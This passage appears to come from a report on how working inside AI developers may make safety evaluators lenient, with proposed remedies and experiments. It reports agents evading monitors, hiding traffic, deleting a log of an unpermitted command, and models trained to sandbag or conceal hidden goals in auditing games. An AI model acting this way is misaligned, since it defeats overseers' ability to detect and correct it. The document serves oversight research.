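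4. The coordinator mixes in transcripts from at least two other developers, prepared in the same way.

5. Two graders score each transcript separately, first without the form and then with it. They keep both scores and give a reason for any change.

6. Once the scores are final, the coordinator reveals which developer each transcript came from. The graders can then read the separate file and comment on it, but not change their scores.

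In the made-up opening example, an agent deleted a log file while freeing disk space. An engineer has told the embedded evaluator that agents tidy up like this all the time, and the evaluator privately rates the incident 3 out of 10 for severity. The coordinator replaces the model's name with "the agent" and the name of the company's computing cluster with "the server", and the transcript becomes number 137 of 300.

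A grader in another city reads it. The rubric assigns a 7 if the agent deleted the only record of a command it had no permission to run. As far as she can tell, it did, so she gives it a 7. Then she opens the form and learns that the server copies its logs to another machine every hour, so the record survived. She lowers her score to 5 and writes down why. She goes no lower because nothing suggests that the agent knew about the copies.

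The drop in the score from 7 to 5 comes from a fact anyone with access can check. The embedded evaluator's score of 3 might reflect something else she knows about the system or sympathy for the engineer, and a single transcript can't show which. If she is milder than the graders on most of the host's transcripts, the group should ask for her reasons before it publishes.

### Where blinding stops working

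A red teamer, who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, has to know what she is attacking. Dror discusses a similar problem with autopsies. A pathologist can't avoid seeing the race of the person who died, but she can judge the X-rays without knowing it. An evaluation group can likewise have attacks graded by people who don't know whose model was attacked, but the people who choose the attacks have to know. So does whoever reaches the final conclusion, because the remaining risk depends on the company's other safeguards.

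Graders may also recognise a model by its style. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which the evidence itself revealed the treatment, such as an X-ray showing ceramic material that indicated the new treatment. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identifies who wrote an anonymous paper 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author has at least 100 earlier papers. Models produce far more text than any scientist, and someone who reads transcripts all day may learn the patterns in their writing.

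The coordinator could have someone reword the transcripts, but an agent's exact words may be the best evidence of whether it was hiding something. It is safer to leave the wording intact and ask graders to guess the developer after they score each transcript. If three developers supplied equal shares, graders guessing at random would be right a third of the time, and a much higher rate would mean that the blinding had failed.

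Competing companies would have to consent to mixing their transcripts. The transcripts show how a company's agents and tools work, and Anthropic has already redacted evidence because it might help rivals. Graders could read the transcripts in a controlled environment that restricts copying, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests for confidential material in general. No rival developers appear to have agreed to pool their transcripts so far.

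Without one, a group can still hide other information from graders. If the host has repaired a monitor and wants to know whether it works, the coordinator can shuffle transcripts from before and after the repair so that graders can't favour the new version. They would still know whose monitor it was, but the host wouldn't need anyone else's permission.

The last difficulty is that anonymizing transcripts may remove context that evaluators need to recognize danger. Deleting a file is trivial on a test machine but serious on a server that holds security records. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a similar, persistent objection to blinding forensic examiners, which is that context makes them more accurate. In reply, it cites a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match and can markedly increase the risk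 of convicting an innocent person. In an AI assessment, sympathy for the engineers would more likely raise the threshold for calling an incident serious.

Graders therefore need the relevant facts without the character references. The form in step 2 is meant to supply those facts, but the embedded evaluator fills it in and could leave out something damaging. Asking the same questions about every developer makes that harder, and graders should be able to send further questions through the coordinator.

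### Do AI graders solve the problem?

An AI model can read thousands of transcripts and doesn't form friendships with the host's staff. But Dror calls it a fallacy that technology protects against bias, and AI graders tend to rate their own output more highly than other judges rate it, a bias called self-preference.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question on a scale of 0 to 5 and ranked them, without seeing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

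| Judge | How many places higher it ranked its own answers | How many points higher it scored its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The ranks and scores can suggest opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition. An evaluation group that looked only at raw severity scores could miss that a harsh judge still favours its own answers.

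Hiding who wrote each answer did not reduce these judges' bias. On 200 questions, Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.24 places when authorship was hidden and 1.15 when it was shown. They suspect that the judges respond to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. Names may matter more in other settings, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling text as the judge's own or as another's biases judges in both directions. A rubric did not help either, as the bias was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions judged without one.

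Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so the experiment compares the judges only with one another. But better answers alone would not produce this bias, because the other judges would also rank them highly.

Models used as judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 9,312 comparisons. No model judged its own output, but support for a family's answers was still 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from that family. The gap ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues also cite Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), who found family bias after adjusting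 for answer quality.

Self-preference varies between models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every image-and-text model it tested, though relatively little in GPT-4o.

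Most of these experiments measured how judges rated the quality of answers. A model that favours its own prose won't necessarily be lenient when a related model deletes logs. But a judge that rates familiar text more highly might also be more likely to treat familiar behaviour as normal, and an evaluation group has little reason to take that risk. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research relied partly on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. A different capable model would be a better choice where one is available.

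Adding judges from other companies reduces the bias. If one judge ranks its own answer 1.22 places too high, the average moves by about 0.15 of a place in a panel of eight, compared with 0.61 in a panel of two. Leaving out the host's models removes that bias, but the remaining graders may rank their own companies' transcripts too high if the pool includes any. A comparison between developers therefore needs graders from a company with no transcripts in the pool.

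AI judges can also be erratic. Those in an experiment by Awuni and colleagues picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. People should therefore grade a random, blinded sample of the transcripts the models scored, as well as any on which the models disagree. One person's grade isn't a reliable standard either. The two people whose ratings Awuni and colleagues used agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so each transcript in the sample would need at least two human graders.

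## Do outside appointment, outside funding and review panels reduce bias?

Other remedies change who chooses the evaluator, who pays her and who checks her work. The best evidence for them comes from a field trial with pollution auditors in India that changed all three at once.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors spend about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, the rules are strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can disqualify auditors who file false reports. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

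Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes over two years:

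1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.

2. They paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of the work and a small profit.

3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.

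4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took measurements at some control plants, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges found under both systems:

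| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

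"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. A reading in that range makes a plant look legal without making it look suspiciously clean. Auditors in the control group reported nearly four times as many such readings as the colleges found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

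About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than control plants, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of that gap came from a few very high readings in the control group. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine, but capping the top 1% of readings reduced the gap to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters did most of the cleaning up. They risked the most severe penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants slightly over the limit. Honest AI assessments may change a developer's behaviour less if nobody penalises it for bad results.

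### Why the trial cannot say which change worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would win business even if a central pool paid them. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or return part of the fee to the plant.

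One clue is that reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. The researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump. Another clue is tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a recent repeat measurement at one of their plants, which suggests that the prospect of a check matters by itself.

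It is less clear how much of this applies to embedded evaluators, because many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their reports were false, while an embedded evaluator who has grown fond of her hosts may sincerely believe what she writes. In the made-up incident from earlier sections, leniency of 0.30 would cut the share of evaluators who send it to the board from 31% to 21%, and reducing leniency to 0.09 would bring the share back up to about 28%.

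Incentives probably work better against deliberate misreporting than against sincere bias. A bonus for accuracy didn't stop the agents in Moore's second experiment from giving biased private estimates.

The trial by Duflo and colleagues is strong evidence that it matters who chooses, pays and checks an auditor. They present it partly as a test of Bazerman's argument about auditors who work closely with a client, but their auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the trial provides very little evidence about the effects of friendship or a sense of belonging.

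### How the same devices would work for AI

AI developers currently choose which evaluators to let in. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes giving that choice to a fund administrator that neither developers nor evaluators would help govern. Evaluation groups would bid with plans for what they would test and how. A committee would compare costs only among plans that met its technical requirements, and could rotate the work if several groups qualified. A developer could object that a group had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not pick a group it expected to be lenient.

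Having a third party assign evaluators removes the commercial reward for leniency and prevents a developer from inviting only sympathetic evaluators. The third party could also ask each group to leave out staff who already have close friends at the developer. But today it would have few experienced groups to choose from besides METR.

With a pooled fund, an evaluator's income no longer depends on the company she is assessing. The same proposal would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, such as delivering the evidence. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bounty on failures could bias them towards harshness. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

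For a group like METR, which already takes no fees from leading developers, a pooled fund might be most useful for covering computing costs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats philanthropic grants as resources an evaluator controls, but credits from a model provider as only partly under her control, because the provider may be able to withdraw them. An evaluator who paid for model access with money from a pooled fund would have one less reason to please the host developer, though she could still hope for a job there.

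A second team could re-examine a random share of the embedded evaluator's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. As few as six verdicts in 200 could produce a bias (see the previous section). If the team re-examined 40 of the 200, it would have about a 74% chance of picking at least one of those six, and the evaluator wouldn't know which verdicts the team would pick.

But a severity rating, unlike a pollution reading, has no correct value. The second team could repeat a technical test to find out whether changing a setting hides an agent from the monitor. If it rated the resulting gap as more serious than the embedded evaluator had, that would show only that the two disagreed. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would also be hard to copy, because paying evaluators to match the second team's ratings would give them a reason to guess those ratings.

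The second team should have little to gain from pleasing either side. The colleges in Gujarat were certified for a different class of plant, so they would never audit the plants in the study themselves. A university group that doesn't seek placements inside developers could play a similar role in AI. It would still need access to the original evidence, and if it could get that only by working in the developer's offices for months, its members could start to feel like insiders too.

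A review panel would read the evidence before publication and judge whether it supported the conclusions. It could also ask which tests the evaluator had considered and dropped, which a second team couldn't learn from the results. There is a precedent in air pollution research. The Health Effects Institute, funded jointly by the American government and the motor industry, has research and review committees that work independently of the funders and of each other.

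The panel in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would instead mainly settle technical disputes after the evaluators had issued their findings, and its members would have had no part in the original work. Developers have a reason to dispute harsh findings but not lenient ones, so a panel that reviewed only disputed findings could correct excessive harshness without correcting leniency. This would push published reports in the developer's favour. The proposal partly guards against this with separate quality checks on assessments that are randomly selected, high-stakes or the subject of complaints. A panel should also automatically review any conclusion that a risk is low.

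This table summarises how each device would affect the four routes to leniency:

| | Membership | Familiarity | Money and careers | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | May weaken it slightly | Can keep out existing friends, but not prevent new friendships | Removes the reward for a lenient reputation | No effect |
| Pooled fund | No effect | No effect | Removes dependence on the host's fees, but not hopes of a job | No effect |
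| Second team | Can expose its effects | Can expose its effects | Makes it riskier to soften a finding | Corrects for it if the team starts from raw evidence |
| Review panel | Can correct some of its effects | Can correct some of its effects | Makes it riskier to soften a conclusion | Helps only if the panel sees more than the evaluator's summary |

Outside appointment, outside funding and review panels don't stop an evaluator from feeling that she belongs at the host developer. An evaluator sent to Anthropic by a neutral body and paid from a neutral fund would still have a badge, a laptop and a desk among the engineers, and could start to think of the safety team as "us". In the minimal group experiments, people favoured groups they had been randomly assigned to, even when they had nothing to gain. Outside appointment might still help a little, because people who had chosen their group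 discriminated more.

### Current proposals and standards

A pooled fund still depends on whoever puts money into it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares several existing models, including Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the money. A pooled fund that relied on AI developers in the same way could give evaluators a reason to please the industry as a whole, even if no single company could cut off their pay.

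The paper therefore favors a compulsory fee. American public companies already pay one to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund government reviews of their clinical trials. AI developers would pay into a fund in advance, with fees based on the complexity of their assessments, and an outside body would approve the fund's budget.

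*Frontier AI Auditing* is less definite about payment. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to developers paying their own auditors. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and use standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. It also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, with standards subject to government approval.

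AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, evaluators need enough access, computing power and time, as well as control over the scope, methods and how they present the results. They should at least be able to ask a model open-ended questions, and ideally be able to examine its internal workings.

SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks and helped write the AEF-1 standard, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs but never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses in each public report whether it received company funding. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything,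 it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

Like editorial control, these rules can't help if an evaluator no longer sees a problem as serious. SecureBio also discloses "other potential conflicts of interest", which could include friendships, but its list of practices doesn't mention them. The standard's lead author, Stosz, and his colleagues advise people not to assess a company if they or their immediate family hold its shares, but this doesn't cover relatives who have no financial stake in the company.

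The two policy papers come closer to addressing the problem of belonging. The cooling-off periods in *Frontier AI Auditing* would give old loyalties time to fade. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats bias as likely even in well-intentioned evaluators, and calls for research on how it affects AI evaluators. It recommends building on work that includes *Implicit Partisanship*, the study of students who memorised a team's names. But its firm rules are mostly about money. For example, evaluators may not sell a company advice on fixing the problems they find. The paper leaves political and ideological conflicts to further research.

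### What the law requires

Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models use the most computing power.

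Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has met its legal duties, including following its own published safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The audit report must name everyone who worked on it and disclose any conflicts of interest they had.

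The developer still chooses the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat before the trial. Even if payment by result is banned, the developer can hire someone else the following year, so an auditor who wants the work again still has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's original rules, unlike this ban, limited how long an audit firm could keep the same client.

The Illinois law also lets a developer require auditors to review sensitive material on its premises. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but working on-site may weaken the independence that the law requires.

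California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", though no developer has to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider how these organisations manage conflicts of interest and whether they have any "operational or management dependence" on the company they assess. The organisations may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

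In Gujarat, the going rate was too low to pay for an honest audit, which suggests that market rates are a weak safeguard. The ban on operational dependence could matter more for embedded evaluators, who may rely on the host for equipment, accounts and permissions. The agency will have to decide whether such reliance counts as operational dependence. According to CIO Dive, a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with its own standards for independence.

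Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to using independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator.

Neither California's SB 813 nor the audit rules in Illinois's SB 315 mention friendships, former colleagues or time spent working alongside the people under assessment, but both could cover them. The Illinois law requires auditors to disclose "any conflicts of interest" and doesn't define that phrase as only financial. California's law mentions financial relationships only as one example of a conflict that an organisation must manage. The California agency could ask evaluators to declare close friendships with the host's staff and how long they have worked in its offices. Disclosure would help readers decide how far to trust a report, but it wouldn't make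 the evaluator stricter.

### Can the panels be captured too?

Potential panel members may have the same ties to developers as the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites earlier findings that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Many of them share social circles with developers' employees and have similar ideas about which risks matter, so agreement among panel members may mean little. Officials can also rely too heavily on industry. For example, SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies.

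Recruiting people from outside AI would reduce this overlap, but they would be more likely to lack relevant expertise. An experienced accountant or forensic scientist can tell whether a conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but may not realise that the evaluator failed to test an important setting.

A mixed panel could partly address both problems. AI specialists would look for missing tests, and people from other fields would question assumptions that the specialists share. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when no single organisation has all the expertise needed. Fixed terms and a rule that members withdraw from cases involving friends or former employers would help keep the panel independent. The panel should also publish dissenting opinions, so that one sceptical member can warn readers even if the others outvote her.

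These measures won't make a panel immune to capture. Duflo and colleagues warned that even their repeat measurements might become less effective over time if the people taking them began to collude with the auditors, and their two-year trial was too short to show whether that would happen. A biased panel can still be useful. Its members don't spend their days with the host's engineers, so they should have less reason than embedded evaluators to excuse a particular team, even if they are just as sympathetic to AI companies in general.

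Review panels can also be too slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a panel that takes six weeks could approve a report on a model that is about to be replaced. To reduce the delay, evaluators could publish urgent factual findings at once and send only their overall judgement of risk to the panel.

Nobody appears to have tested review panels for AI assessments in a trial like the one in Gujarat. Checking a random sample has better evidence, although it was tested only alongside other changes. It also needs fewer people than a standing panel, and an evaluation group can start without a new law or a national fund. A panel would be most useful for the final judgement that a risk is acceptable, because a second team cannot check that judgement by repeating a measurement.

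## Does better access outweigh the bias, and how could both be measured?

Keeping evaluators out of a developer's offices is the simplest way to stop them from feeling that they belong there, but they would then miss whatever only an insider can see. Whether excluding them is better depends on how much they would miss and how much of it a lenient insider would leave out of the report.

### What evaluators can see only from inside

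Apollo Research points to three limits of testing a finished model from outside. A model may do its worst damage inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which outside testers don't receive with the model. And the model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

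But the cases that Charnock and colleagues collect mostly support it. METR described the flaw that let an agent hide its traffic from Anthropic's monitor as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. METR also found that the monitor missed subagents, to which an agent delegates parts of its work, and Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. Both faults were outside the model, so testing the model would not have exposed them.

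Some evidence also disappears before release. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model said it suspected it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of scheming can likewise grow during training and then become hidden, because the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims that Apollo is now checking at OpenAI. Two of these claims, about training and about use inside the company, concern events that outsiders cannot observe.

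A company's own figures are a poor substitute for an embedded evaluator's access. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, yet the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An embedded evaluator might have missed that gap too.

These are mostly arguments for access, which doesn't strictly require working in the developer's office. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator could in theory work remotely with the permissions of a remote employee. They prefer the office because she would pick up more context there, get quicker answers and handle secrets more safely. But a remote evaluator with those permissions might find nearly as much and form fewer friendships with the staff.

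Evaluators also need enough people to make use of their access. The Hugging Face investigation involved about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked on site for a total of six days. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

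### Who sets the questions

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* raises a different objection, which would apply even if every embedded evaluator were impartial. Developers already largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work and what the public learns, and embedding makes that arrangement look normal. The paper argues that the resulting system "can appear formally independent while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms".

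The paper is concerned partly with harms that developers have little reason to ask about. For example, an employer might use a model to screen job applicants, and whether it does so fairly depends on how the employer uses it. Six evaluators working in the developer's offices and looking for signs of scheming would not learn whether the screening was fair. If most of the money and talent goes into such placements, the field may become very good at answering developers' questions but learn little about other people's.

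OpenAI's pilots partly support the objection. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access. He still thinks the evaluators are credible and their investigations valuable, and he points out that nobody forced OpenAI to host them.

But outside evaluators work on developers' terms too. According to the same paper, developers have given them too little information and time. Moving embedded evaluators out of the companies wouldn't help with that. The paper's proposed remedies would work for both embedded and outside evaluators. A neutral arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass an assessment by withholding information.

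### How much leniency would cancel the gain

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer's safeguards have 100 serious flaws. An embedded team finds 80 of them and an outside team finds 50. The outside team reports everything it finds, but the embedded team is lenient and leaves some of its findings out. It still brings more flaws to light than the outside team as long as

80 × share reported > 50,

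so it must report more than 50/80, or 62.5%, of what it finds. It could drop 29 of its 80 findings and still come out one ahead.

That is a lot of leniency. In the factory audits, returning auditors recorded 4% fewer violations, and if the embedded team left out the same share of its 80 flaws, it would still report 77. The hypothetical evaluator who lost a tenth of the serious problems at each of five points of judgement passed on only 59%. However, two of those points, choosing the tests and deciding how hard to push the model, affect what she finds rather than what she reports. If the 80 already allows for those two, the other three leave 0.9³, or 73%, and she would report about 58 flaws.

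The break-even share is just the outside team's detection rate divided by the embedded team's, so it varies a great deal with the kind of flaw. The rates in this table are also invented:

| Kind of flaw | Embedded team finds | Outside team finds | Embedded team must report more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting that hides an agent's traffic from the monitor | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| All flaws, as in the example above | 80% | 50% | 62.5% |
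| Harmful answers from the released model | 85% | 80% | 94% |

Even a very lenient insider is better than an outsider at exposing faults in a company's internal systems. But when evaluating a released model's behaviour, a little leniency cancels the insider's advantage, so developers and evaluation groups might as well leave that work to outsiders.

### What the break-even share leaves out

The number of reported flaws doesn't show how accurately readers will estimate the number left undisclosed. Suppose the embedded team reports 65% of its findings, or 52 flaws, slightly more than the outside team's 50. A reader who knows that embedded teams find 80% of flaws, and who trusts them to report everything, will estimate that there were 52/0.8 = 65 flaws and that 13 remain undisclosed, when 48 actually do. The same calculation from the outside team's report gives 50/0.5 = 100 flaws, so its reader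 correctly concludes that 50 remain undisclosed. The embedded team has disclosed two more flaws but left its reader with far too much confidence in the developer. A board that relies on its report to give agents more freedom may be worse off than if it had used the outside team's.

A lenient evaluator may also report every flaw but understate how serious some of them are. In the made-up incident from earlier sections, 31% of the outside evaluators would report it to the company's board. If ratings of all the flaws were spread in the same way, about 15 of the 50 flaws the outside team found would reach the board. If the embedded team were more lenient by d = 0.32, only 21% of the 80 flaws it found, or about 16, would reach the board. That is one more than from the outside team, although the embedded team found 30 more flaws. At about d = 0.37, which is also the gap between the two groups of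 auditors in Moore's first experiment, the board would hear about roughly the same number of flaws from each team.

A narrow scope can have the same effect even if the evaluators aren't lenient. If the embedded team is allowed to examine only the systems that contain 60 of the 100 flaws, it will find 48, fewer than an outside team that can examine every system.

Other omissions favour embedding. An engineer can fix a flaw that the evaluator mentions privately but leaves out of the public report. Anthropic could have fixed the subagent bug without publishing anything about it. So an embedded team that publishes less than 62.5% of its findings may still make the company's systems safer than an outside team would, although the public would know less about the remaining risk.

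A developer can also use both embedded and outside evaluators. If the embedded team reports 52% of all the flaws, the outside team reports 50%, and the two search independently, together they report 1 − (0.48 × 0.50), or 76%. The real figure would be lower, since a flaw that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the other. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. Outside teams that assessed the same question could join that comparison, and if the embedded teams' conclusions were consistently milder, that would be a first sign of leniency.

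### Planting flaws to see who finds them

Nobody knows the real detection rates, because nobody knows how many flaws a developer's safeguards have. Researchers can solve this problem by planting flaws themselves, and they have begun to do so with AI models.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "auditing game" by Marks and colleagues from the same year. One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model learned to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model. Several identified the objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data, while the team without the data failed. This is some of the most direct evidence for the argument from access, though it comes from one model and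 a few teams.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which the models might be sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They missed one and wrongly accused all three decoys, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. Another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models helped them catch the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

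More access helped here too, but not by much. The decoys also show why a test of evaluators needs to include models that aren't sandbagging. If all five models had been sandbagging, a team that accused every one would have scored perfectly. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, counting those from a practice round, are too few to estimate how often such methods work.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran more trials by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of attempts.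 The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the investigated model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue.

Tools that read or altered the models' internal workings did less well. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models and made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored a useful tool, couldn't tell its signal from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. An embedded evaluator with six weeks and access to all of a company's Slack could have the same problems. But embedding offers more than access to a model's internals, and the study doesn't cover flaws in a company's monitoring.

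A developer's head of security could also build an isolated copy of its monitoring system, plant ten faults in it, and have an embedded team and an outside team look for them. The outside team would work from whatever documents and remote access such teams normally get. Each team's private log would show how many faults it found, and comparing the log with the team's report would show what share of them it reported. Both figures could then be used in the break-even calculation. The log could undercount the faults found, though, because an evaluator might not record a fault she had already persuaded herself was harmless.

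The investigators in these games had every reason to find the flaw and no colleagues to protect, so the games measure skill and access but not leniency, which would have to be measured in a different experiment.

### An experiment to measure leniency

The experiment would take evaluators who are willing to work either inside or outside a developer and randomly assign each to one or the other. After some weeks, both groups would rate the severity of the same transcripts of AI agents at work. Without random assignment, any difference in their ratings might come from the sort of person who likes working at AI companies, or whom the companies like to invite.

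The researchers would write most of the transcripts and plant flaws in many of them. Perhaps a quarter of the transcripts would contain no flaws. Before the first placement, a panel with no ties to the developer would agree on a severity rating for each flaw and publish an encrypted copy, so that nobody could adjust the ratings later.

Evaluators would describe what the agent did in each transcript and rate how serious it was. Collecting both answers separates leniency from a lack of skill. An evaluator who doesn't notice that the agent deleted a log may lack skill, while one who describes the deletion accurately but rates it 3, where the panel rated it 7, may be lenient.

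An embedded evaluator may also know something about the company's systems that the panel doesn't. The transcripts should therefore come from an invented system that no evaluator has worked on, and everybody should receive the same fact sheet about it. The system would have to look like the developer's own work, or the embedded evaluators would have no reason to go easy on it.

Invented transcripts also contain no trade secrets, so the researchers could label the same transcript as the host developer's for some evaluators and as another company's for others, without asking rivals to share anything but their names. If embedded evaluators are milder only when they see the host's name, their relationship with the host is the likely cause. If they are milder about every company, they may have got used to how AI developers work. The labels would mislead some participants, so the researchers should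 warn everyone beforehand that some details may be false and explain afterwards which ones were.

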